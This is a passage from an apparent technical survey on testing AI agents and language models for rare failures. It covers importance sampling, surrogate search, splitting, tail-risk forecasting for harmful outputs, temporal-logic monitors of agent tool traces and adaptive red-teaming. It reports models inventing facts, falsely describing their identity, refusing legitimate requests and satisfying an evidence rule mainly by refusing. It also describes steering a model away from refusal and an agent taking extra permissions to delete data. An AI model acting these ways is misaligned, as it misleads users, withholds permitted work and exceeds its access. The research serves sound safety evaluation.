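1. Draw a situation from ordinary use.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the agent in each situation kept. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary draws.

A failure adds 5 to the total if its predicted probability was 0.04, and 100 if it was 0.0001. If every prediction is twice as high as it should be, the errors in steps 3 and 4 cancel out, so only the relative sizes of the predictions matter. This is useful because a predictor that learned from weaker agents tends to overestimate how often the final agent fails.

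The predictor made finding a failure 198 and 3,100 times more efficient, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times more efficient. The gain is smaller for estimation because the predictor has to give a reasonable probability to every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while finding a failure takes only one bad situation.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. With random sampling, 36 of the 50 had not failed once by the end of the evaluation, so the tester would have had no basis for choosing among them. The agent chosen with the predictor's help failed less than a third as often as the one chosen using random sampling. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so simply taking the last agent would not have been safe.

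### Whether strong and weak agents fail alike

The method relies on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough if the failures looked nothing alike. They argue that their accurate estimates show the predictor covered all the important failures. However, they could check this only because they had also run the agents 5 million times on driving and 20 million times on the humanoid, and a tester who could do that many ordinary runs wouldn't need the predictor.

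Another method was to replay the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This usually found a failure by a humanoid agent in about 10,000 runs, far fewer than random sampling needed. But one of the five agents no longer failed in any of those situations, although it did fail in others.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *DREAMTEST*. They took situations from the training logs of three agents and ran the final version of each agent in them. One agent parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one drives a simulated car called DonkeyCar from camera images.

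| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, passed with the final agent | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed with the final agent | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate with the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

For the humanoid, the final agent passed roughly 60% of the situations that had failed in training. More than half of its failures were in situations that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes must be luck, since each version was run only once in each situation and the result can depend on chance. Even so, a list of old failures is a poor guide to which individual situations will fail.

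The logs still helped predict which kinds of situation were dangerous. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them and used it to rank situations it hadn't seen. They then measured the share of real failures among the top-ranked situations, averaged over different cut-offs. The classifier scored 6.1% on parking, 14.9% on the humanoid and 23.5% on DonkeyCar. These scores are about two to four times the failure rate, which is what a random ordering would score.

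So the assumption holds better for kinds of situation than for individual ones. But these agents failed in at least 1% of situations, so the results don't show whether the assumption would hold for an agent that fails once in a million runs. The few remaining failures of such an agent may have little in common with those of its predecessors.

To limit the damage if the assumption is wrong, Uesato and colleagues suggest using half the runs for ordinary sampling and accepting its estimate if it finds several failures. The tester then needs at most twice as many runs as with ordinary sampling alone. This wouldn't have helped with the robot and the dog, because 300 ordinary runs would probably have found no failures, and the tester would have used the wrong estimate.

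### Searches that rediscover old failures

Later researchers used such a predictor as a surrogate to guide a search. In INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, a classifier trained on the agent's log guides hill climbing or a genetic algorithm. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes an extension that also rewards situations for differing from one another.

These classifiers use only the initial situation. DreamTest, the surrogate that Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also uses the step-by-step records in the log. It is a world model that predicts what the agent will observe and do next, and whether the run will fail. Given a new situation, it generates several complete imagined runs and averages their predicted outcomes.

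Imagining the run helped most where failure depended on a long series of decisions. On DonkeyCar, the ranking score was 39.3% with imagined runs and 17.7% when the same model judged the situation directly (here the researchers used the outcomes recorded in training). On the humanoid, the scores were nearly equal, at 21.0% and 20.5%, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether it keeps its balance.

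Each method then proposed 50 situations, and Xu and colleagues ran the agent in all of them. With its best search algorithm, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures on parking, 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance. Random sampling found fewer than one on parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on the humanoid.

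INDAGO's searches start from failures in the training log, and earlier evaluations counted every failure the searches returned, whether or not it was new. When Xu and colleagues paired DreamTest with a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed situations failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures already in the log. Ranking 3,000 freshly drawn roads produced three times as many new failures as the genetic algorithm.

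Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new if its situation differed from the logged failures even in the fourth decimal place, so a new failure may be an old one with a slightly different starting position. They therefore also grouped failures by how the run unfolded. On DonkeyCar, the new failures found by the genetic algorithm covered an average of 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 for those found by ranking. Testers who report a failure count should also say how many of the failures were already known and how many kinds there were.

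Guidance does not always help. Xu and colleagues also tested a version of MDPFuzz from an earlier replicability study. MDPFuzz changes situations step by step and can favour those that lead the agent into unfamiliar states. On the parking task, it found 0.5 new failures in 50 runs with this guidance and 0.7 without it, while random sampling found 0.5. With so few failures, the comparison rules out only a large advantage from the guidance.

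None of these counts is a failure rate. DreamTest's scores are not probabilities either, because its training deliberately over-represented failures. The scores could still guide importance sampling, which needs only their relative sizes, as long as they are never close to zero where the agent can fail.

### Making danger more likely during a run

A tester can also change the odds of dangerous events while a run is in progress. In a driving simulator, for example, the tester can make other cars cut in more often than real drivers do. The weight of the run is the product of the ratios for all the random choices the tester altered.

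Suppose that another car cuts in at a given moment with probability 1 in 1,000 in real traffic and 1 in 10 in the test. If it cuts in and causes a crash, the crash's weight is multiplied by 0.01. Each moment when it doesn't cut in multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. One such factor has little effect, but 50 of them multiply to about 185. If the car then cuts in and causes a crash at the next moment, that crash has a weight of about 1.85, compared with 1 in ordinary traffic.

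Tests therefore work better if they alter the odds only at moments when an accident is possible. Feng and colleagues did this in a 2023 *Nature* paper on validating the safety of autonomous vehicles. They trained the surrounding vehicles with reinforcement learning, using only the safety-critical moments from driving data, and corrected the crash rate with importance weights. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

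Such tests usually rely on a simplified model of the car to decide which moments are dangerous. If the real car has different weaknesses from the model, the test will create the wrong dangerous situations. The same concern applies to Uesato and colleagues' weaker agents. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this by combining several models of the car and adjusting the weight given to each as results come in.

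A language model's answer is also a long series of random choices, one for each word or part of a word. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They made a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then sampled answers from that version. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the less safe version would.

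Angell and colleagues use the same idea as Uesato and colleagues, but with a deliberately weakened version of the model instead of an earlier one. Their method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. To avoid missing answers that only the original model would give, they mixed the two models' word probabilities, choosing the mixture that gave the most accurate estimates.

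Weakening the model further is not always better. For this kind of test, Yang and colleagues give the relative variance of the estimate as

Var(P̂)/P_fail² = (1 − r + D)/(r · n).

Here r is the share of test samples that fail, and D measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in ordinary use. D is zero when both contain the same kinds of failure in the same proportions. Pushing the altered model harder towards failure raises r, but it often makes the model fail in the same few ways, which raises D.

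Yang and colleagues' own method adjusts the neural network's weights to make the failure more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. The signal that guides this search doesn't have to define the failure. For instance, if the failure is that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, the search can make delete commands more likely, while the pass-or-fail check counts only runs in which the agent does both.

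The tests mostly used simple events, such as a particular word appearing in the output, so that the true probabilities could be known. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

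Both studies estimate the chance of a bad output from one fixed prompt, and both need access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations, but the extension would also require a realistic model of the user.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

If runs do have a graded score, a tester can estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. This method is known as splitting, or subset simulation. For a car that must not hit a pedestrian, the score could be the smallest distance between them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the general formula for a score s that must reach a failure level τ:

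P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L₍K−1₎).

The tester might start with 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 that came closest to a collision, which set the first level. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly at random, in a way that respects the ordinary probabilities and keeps the run at least as close to a collision as the current level. The closest 100 of the new set define the next level. If it takes six such steps to reach a collision, the probability of a collision is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

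This takes somewhat more than 6,000 runs, because some of the changed copies have to be rejected. If the copies were fully independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

Splitting doesn't work if runs only pass or fail, because it needs levels between the two. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not comparing their predictor with splitting. A robustness score from signal temporal logic provides these levels for many controllers, but flat scores and masking can mislead splitting as they can mislead a search.

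Liu and colleagues show what happens when the score is poor. They estimated how often the story-writing model would produce a toxic story from a prompt whose true probability of producing one was about 1 in 80,000. At regular intervals they grouped the unfinished stories, copied some from small groups, dropped some from large ones, and adjusted the weights so the estimate stayed right on average.

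The method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling when it grouped stories by how toxic the text already was. Early in a story, nearly every text looked equally harmless. The best version that grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score needed less than half as many samples as ordinary sampling. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero.

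An estimate of zero is especially dangerous because it looks like a perfect result. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on which errors do more harm. They estimated how often small language models would pick a particular rare word. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate than the best alternative for two of the three models and nearly tied with it for the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

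### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Developers often want to know what will happen over far more queries than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from how quickly the worst result grows as the number of queries increases. The result for each query x is f*(x), the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This gives graded information that a single pass does not, since a query that passes once may have a failure probability of one in a million or one in ten.

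The method converts each probability f*(x) into a score, −ln(−ln f*(x)), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries needed to see a score that high. The line implies that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then fail about once in 60 attempts, although a test with 1,000 queries and one response to each would probably have found no failures.

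Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

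In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities. This takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. They confirmed the pattern in a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 responses per query, which takes much more compute. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling for this step.

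Small changes in wording can change these probabilities by many orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the reworded questions at random, so both parts contained versions of the same originals. Predicting results for entirely new questions would be harder.

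Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would break that assumption. An optimised search for bad prompts doesn't depend on it, but as Jones and colleagues point out, the search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

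## Testing language-model agents: replayed cases against adaptive search

A language model with tools might look up an order, check the customer's identity and issue a refund. A tester sets up one situation for such an agent by writing the customer's request, filling the order database and the mailbox, and telling a simulated customer, usually another language model, what to ask for. The trace is a list of tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run.

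These situations are harder to search than pedal settings. A tester can press a throttle slightly further, but there is no obvious small step from one email to another, and changing a few words can completely change what the agent does. Most requirements also have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying.

Repeated runs of the same task often give different results too. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in published results for TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, about a third of agent-task pairs include both successes and failures. Because results vary, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) allows a test to pass, fail or be inconclusive. Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 runs to detect a drop of ten percentage points in one situation's success rate, with a 5% chance of a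 false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. A suite of 50 situations would then take 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. The figure of 100 is about right if the tester already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If the tester has to measure both versions, each needs about 220 runs.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

Testers can write rules for these traces in linear temporal logic (LTL). It resembles signal temporal logic, but its atoms are events that either happen at a step or don't, and its operators have no time limits. "No refund before the customer's identity is confirmed" becomes

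(not refund until identity confirmed) or always (not refund).

"Until" alone would require the confirmation to happen at some point, so an agent that only told a customer the shop's opening hours would break the rule. The second half of the formula allows such a run.

Another rule, which Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use as an example, is that the agent must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives:

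always (if invoice received then eventually invoice paid).

A program can detect a breach of the refund rule as soon as the agent issues the refund, but it can't detect a breach of the invoice rule until the run ends, because the agent could still pay. Alamdari and colleagues' monitor therefore reports after each step whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. To do this, it rewrites the rule as the condition the rest of the run must satisfy. When an invoice arrives, the invoice rule becomes "eventually pay, and keep following the original rule". Once the agent pays, only the original rule remains.

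Both formulas miss some errors, such as an agent confirming Ana's identity and then refunding Ben, or paying only one of two invoices. Elkoussy and Perez's language lets the tester write "for every customer", and the checker then applies the rule separately to each customer in the trace. The language's atoms can also refer to what a tool returned, so an identity check that found no match need not count as a confirmation.

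Automatic translation from English is not yet a safe way to avoid such gaps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking what these agents do. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The planning language isn't LTL, but a mistranslated rule is dangerous in either because the checker will apply it without flagging the error.

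### Monitors compared with language-model judges

A tester could skip the formula and ask another language model to read the trace and decide whether the agent broke a rule written in English. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their agents planned truck deliveries, cooked a meal in a text game and carried out a simulated science task, under rules about the order of events, such as delivering one package before another. Some judge models received only the trace and the rules. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and some of these were also given a correct list of the events at each step. In the other method, a language model only labelled the events, and the monitor applied the rules.

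Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs with the F1 measure, which is high only if a method finds most violations and raises few false alarms. The monitor did best, and even with small models labelling events for it, it did at least as well as the largest models judging alone. Giving the judging models a correct list of events did not reliably help them, so reasoning about the order of events must have caused much of their difficulty.

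The experiment's correct answers came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, so the monitor could lose points only when a model mislabelled an event. The experiment shows that judges often misapplied the rules, but it can't test whether a formula expresses what its author wanted.

Alamdari and colleagues found a similar result in a simpler experiment. They generated artificial logs and asked models whether one event was followed at some point by another. Smaller models started making more mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy was close to chance at longer distances. The strongest models handled this rule at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance on more complex rules. Newer models may stay accurate over longer distances, but a monitor with correct labels makes no such mistakes at any distance.

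Checking the trace can reveal faults that checking the final answer would miss. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, such as fetching a list of numbers and sending the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another. For each task, a program derived rules from a correct trace, covering which tools to call, in what order, how often and with what arguments. The compliance score is

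1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

Each model made 360 runs. These are the results for four of them.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Checks on overall call order passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

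DeepSeek-V4-Pro was nearly always right but passed few of the checks on order. Some of these failures may be harmless, because rules derived from one correct trace can forbid other correct traces. Elkoussy and Perez found, for example, that models sometimes made several calls at once when the correct trace made them one after another. An identity check, however, must come before the refund to serve its purpose.

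In another experiment, they asked models where functions were defined in 16 public code repositories. The rule was that every file or function named in the answer had to appear in something a tool had returned. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the model was relying on memory. Telling it to use only retrieved evidence raised the share of answers that satisfied the rule from 0% to 3.7%, but most of the gain came from refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they name no files or functions.

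### Where a graded score could come from

A yes-or-no rule gives a search no guidance until it finds the first failure. There are several ways to construct a graded score, but all of them can mislead.

A tester can score each run by how far the agent got towards a breach. For the refund rule, the agent might score one point for opening the order, two for preparing a refund and three for issuing it without an identity check. But a careful agent may always prepare the refund before asking for identification. Its ordinary runs would then look like near misses, and the search would needlessly concentrate on them.

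Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score is 1 for every run that breaks no rule, so it can't distinguish a near miss from an easy pass. When a run does break rules, its score depends on their weights. With ten equally weighted rules, a run that breaks three formatting rules scores 0.7, and a run that breaks only the refund rule scores 0.9. A search for low scores would favor the formatting errors. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that one early arithmetic mistake can break every rule that depends on it, so they gave those rules less weight.

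They used the score to train a small model, not to search for failures. The score made up half of the training reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a correct trace. The model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. This improvement makes it plausible that such a score could also guide a search, though training and searching are different problems.

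The share of repeated runs that fail is closer to what the tester wants to know, but measuring it takes many runs. Ten runs of a situation will probably all pass whether it fails 5% of the time or 1%, so the search will often get the same result for both. Selecting the situation with the worst result also tends to overstate its failure rate. If 100 situations each fail 10% of the time and the tester runs each one ten times, there is a 72% chance that at least one will fail four or more times. The tester should run that situation again before reporting that it fails 40% of the time.

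Alamdari and colleagues use a monitor to estimate risk during a run. It samples several possible continuations by the agent and calculates the share that break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is too high, the monitor intervenes, for example by reminding the agent of the rule. For every combination of model and environment they tried, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations. A tester could also use this share to guide an adaptive search, but it would miss violations that take more than three steps to develop. The sampled continuations also include no new replies from the environment, so the search could miss violations that depend on what a tool returns.

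A language-model judge can score runs directly, for instance by rating how serious a failure was. However, the search may find situations in which the judge is wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless runs for serious failures, a search for high ratings will keep returning to whatever causes the mistake.

The trace also contains information that a verdict leaves out. Bhardwaj summarises each trace as a short list of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used, then tests whether the numbers differ between two versions. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour, whereas comparing pass rates detected none. But a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the agent worse, so someone still has to decide whether it matters.

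### Replaying seed cases or adapting them

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed suite with an adaptive search on seven models. The Microsoft Research system uses one language model to write tests and another to judge the results, in this case Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both were also among the seven models tested, along with GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

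The agent tests drew on 3,254 seed cases, most of them from two public benchmarks. The agents' tools for files, email, databases and similar services were imitations that recorded each call and returned a fixed reply. In the replay condition, the agent received each seed case unchanged. In the adaptive condition, the system ran one new test in each of 3,200 rounds and used earlier results to decide what to test next.

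The adaptive system first tries every category of risk once. After that it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a method that favours categories with many failures while still trying those with few tests. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

and it tests the category with the highest draw. A category with no failures in ten tests will usually draw a low number. One with five failures in ten will usually draw a number near 0.5. A category without any tests could draw anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so it beats the category with five failures half the time.

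The test writer then receives the chosen category, short descriptions of recent tests, excerpts from the agent's responses and the judge's reasons. It must make the new test differ from earlier ones, for example in subject, language or format. For every fourth test, the writer is told to start from a seed case.

Replay found almost no failures in the agent tests, while the adaptive system found many in every model that had a replay result for comparison. One category, malicious tools, accounted for most of the tests and most of the failures.

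Zhang and colleagues state that these results are not rates of failure in use, since the search deliberately returns to categories where it has already found failures. Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on the search. They kept Kimi as the model under test and had each of the seven models take each of the other two roles, using text-only tests. Replay produced failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge, while adaptive search produced rates of 8.1% to 77.0%. On average, Kimi failed 57.8% of the tests written by GPT and 12.7% of those written by Gemini.

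Zhang and colleagues also point out that the failure rate stabilizes as a run gets longer. With GPT writing the tests, the average over the seven judges was 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285. This stability provides little information about the agent, because a running average always moves less as tests accumulate, and the averages for individual judges settled anywhere from 27.7% with Claude to 77.0% with Gemini.

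### Whether learning from results made the difference

Unlike replay, the adaptive condition both used earlier results and ran new tests. Many of these tests may not have started from a seed case, although Zhang and colleagues describe both conditions as drawing on the same seed cases. In a separate run of 41 tests to check their record-keeping, only four used a seed case, and the model generated the other 37 without one.

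The new tests may also have been harder or measured something else. One set of seeds in Zhang and colleagues' text-only tests came from public benchmarks about harmful requests. On the tests adapted from those seeds, models often failed in ways such as inventing facts, making false claims about their identity and refusing legitimate requests. Direct compliance with harmful requests was among the least common kinds of failure. A model could therefore look much worse in the adaptive condition because the tests covered other weaknesses.

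The advantage of adaptation is much less consistent when Zhang and colleagues group those results by the ability tested. Three abilities have results for all seven models in both conditions. In these 21 comparisons, the average risk score was higher with adaptive tests in 13 and lower in eight. Adaptive tests gave lower average scores for four of the seven models on the ability to use tools within proper limits. The paper doesn't give the number of tests behind each figure, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

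The judge is a smaller concern. Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi filled all three roles, and they agreed with 98.9% of them. Each model made its own assessment, then saw Kimi's verdict before giving its final answer. But their agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since language models may share the same mistakes. Claude had the lowest failure rate in the agent tests, but it had also written them, so the experiment can't show whether it was more reliable or just better at handling its own tests.

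A fairer comparison would add a third condition, in which the same model writes 3,200 new tests from the seed cases without seeing any results. If those tests found nearly as many failures as the adaptive search, the tester could put them in a fixed suite. The language model that broke six requirements on its first attempt at control systems also had the advantage of good initial guesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effects of the system's parts and recommend comparing the system with randomly expanded test sets on equal budgets.

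There is reason to expect some benefit from the feedback, because the search continues after its first failure and can use the failures it has found. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures and the thirteenth found one. The system devoted 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass to the two weakest categories. The search responded as intended, but without the third condition there is no way to tell how many extra failures this response produced.

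Even so, the result suggests that an agent that passes a replay of thousands of published cases may fail many new ones on the same general subjects.

### Dividing repeated runs among known tasks

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied a narrower use of feedback. Their method selects which tasks in an existing suite to run again and does not create new tests.

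They used 70 tasks in which an agent helps an airline customer book, change or cancel a flight. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. The researchers recorded 824 runs, 6 to 17 per task. They then simulated different ways of allocating a limited number of runs by drawing results from these records, and repeated each simulation 30 times.

Each task had an impact score, fixed in advance, for how much a failure would matter. It was 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed something and involved a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 if the agent only had to look something up. A policy earned the task's impact score each time a run failed. The researchers compared its total with that of an ideal policy that knew every result beforehand.

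The main policy uses Thompson sampling but multiplies each draw by the task's impact score. Before a task's first run, the policy predicts the chance of failure from features such as whether the customer wants to change the date. This prediction counts as much as two runs of the task. The table gives each policy's share of the ideal total.

| Policy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
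| Every task in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The main policy scored about three and a half times as much as running every task in turn with 50 runs, but only about 1.2 times as much with 700, because by then any policy has used most of the 824 recorded runs. The two middle policies mostly choose the task with the highest value so far, treat an untried task as certain to fail, and pick at random one time in ten. The policy that multiplies impact by failure rate came within four points of the main one at 50 runs, so most of the benefit doesn't require a statistical model.

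The scoring rule rewards repeated failures of the same task. The ideal policy's 50 runs were all failures with an impact of 5. They could have come from as few as four or five tasks, since the average task had about 12 recorded runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's cost figures imply that their main policy saw about 44 failures in its 50 runs, compared with about 22 for running every task in turn. But those 22 failures were in 22 different tasks, almost half of the 46 that ever failed. A developer looking for different faults to fix might therefore prefer the simpler method of running every task in turn. Repeated failures are more useful to a tester who wants to know how consistently an important task fails.

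Running every task in turn is also a weak version of a fixed suite, because it ignores the impact scores. A tester could schedule the irreversible actions first without using any results. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury didn't test that ordering, so their comparison with uniform allocation doesn't separate the value of feedback from the value of knowing which tasks matter.

GPT-4o failed about 42% of the time on these tasks, which gives an adaptive policy many failures to learn from. If an agent failed only once in 1,000 runs, 50 runs would probably all pass, and the policy would have to rely on its impact scores and initial guesses alone.

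### Choosing tasks before the first run

Asgari and colleagues asked how much a tester can gain by choosing tasks without any results from the agent. They collected published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks, which covered software repair, web browsing, customer service and other work. They compared 14 ways of selecting 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks. For each selection, they measured how closely its success rate matched the agent's rate on the whole benchmark and how many failures it contained.

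One method divides tasks into categories and takes one task from each in turn. For software repair, the categories combine features such as the project, the length of the description and whether the description includes an error message. Another method has Claude Sonnet 5 rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 4 on five aspects, such as how hard it will be to find the fault, and selects the tasks with the highest totals. The table shows median results across 13 agents for 100 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

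| Selection method | Error in success rate | Failures found | Cost of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| One task from each category in turn | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 |
| One task from each cluster of similar texts in turn | 14.0 points | 40.7 | $57 |
| Highest judged difficulty | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 |

Selecting by category gave the most accurate estimate on five of the ten benchmarks. Selecting by judged difficulty, in one of its variants, found the most failures on most of the benchmarks. No method was best at both, because a selection full of hard tasks makes the agent look worse than it is. An error of 25.8 points would make an agent that solves 73% of the benchmark appear to solve about 47%.

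The category method doesn't always improve on random selection. On a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. On SWE-bench Verified, it produces an unbalanced sample. It divides the 500 tasks into 89 categories. Thirty of these contain a single task, while the largest five contain 35.4% of all tasks. Drawing 100 tasks from the categories in turn gives the largest five at most ten places. This does little harm if small and large categories have similar failure rates, but the error doesn't necessarily shrink as the sample grows. With half of the benchmark, the category method was off by 2.8 points and random selection by 1.6.

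Using the difficulty ratings nearly doubled the number of failures found, without any feedback from the agent. This fits the argument that a fixed list can include knowledge of where failures are likely. The ratings might partly reflect memory of the benchmark, since Claude could have seen the tasks in training. Asgari and colleagues repeated the ratings with GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends before several of the benchmarks appeared, and found a similar overall pattern.

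Hard tasks also take longer to run. On SWE-bench Verified, dividing cost by failures gives about $1.64 per failure for random selection and $1.51 for selection by judged difficulty, before adding about $8 for the difficulty ratings, which a tester can reuse for other agents. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, random selection was cheaper, at about $1.95 per failure compared with $2.35 for judged difficulty. The advantage of selecting by judged difficulty is therefore mostly that it takes fewer runs to find each failure, which still matters if people have to supervise each run or read its trace.

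A failure in these benchmarks usually means that the agent didn't complete the task. Breaking a rule is a different kind of failure and may have little to do with difficulty. An agent can refund the wrong person in a conversation that any judge would rate as easy, so a tester looking for such breaches would need ratings of how likely the situation is to trigger the rule.

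## Checking the violations found and dividing the test budget

A run that breaks a requirement may reveal a fault in the agent, but it may also come from a badly written rule, an impossible situation or a quirk of the simulator. Testers can sort these out by checking, in order:

1. whether the failure happens again
2. whether the requirement is right
3. whether any agent could have avoided the failure
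4. whether the situation could arise in use
5. whether the failure also occurs outside the simulator
6. whether it duplicates one already found.

The cheap checks mostly come first. Removing duplicates is also cheap, so a tester should do it before paying for a test track.

### Replaying the failure

Rerunning a test doesn't always produce the same result. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes a search for failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Many of the failures were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive after many tests, so it makes sense to restart it before a replay. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes, such as variation in a neural network's computation time and delays in messages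 between a robot's components.

Ten replays will almost certainly reproduce a failure that occurs half the time. But if it occurs 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten replays will pass. Long searches find many such failures. If an agent fails 1% of the time in every situation, a search of 1,000 runs will record about ten counterexamples, and most of them will pass every replay. These failures are real, but nothing about the recorded situations explains them. The tester should report them as occasional failures and use random draws to estimate how common they are.

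Companies have no general solution to this problem. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies working on automated driving. A tester at a Chinese carmaker described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, even with suppliers' help.

If a failure repeats, the tester can simplify the situation by removing one part at a time and running it again, a method called delta debugging. If the car still hits the pedestrian without the rain, the tester can leave the rain out. Chance can also mislead the tester here. If the car fails half the time with or without rain, a single dry run has a 50% chance of passing, which would wrongly suggest that the rain mattered. The chance that five dry runs all pass is about 3%.

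### Wrong requirements and unavoidable failures

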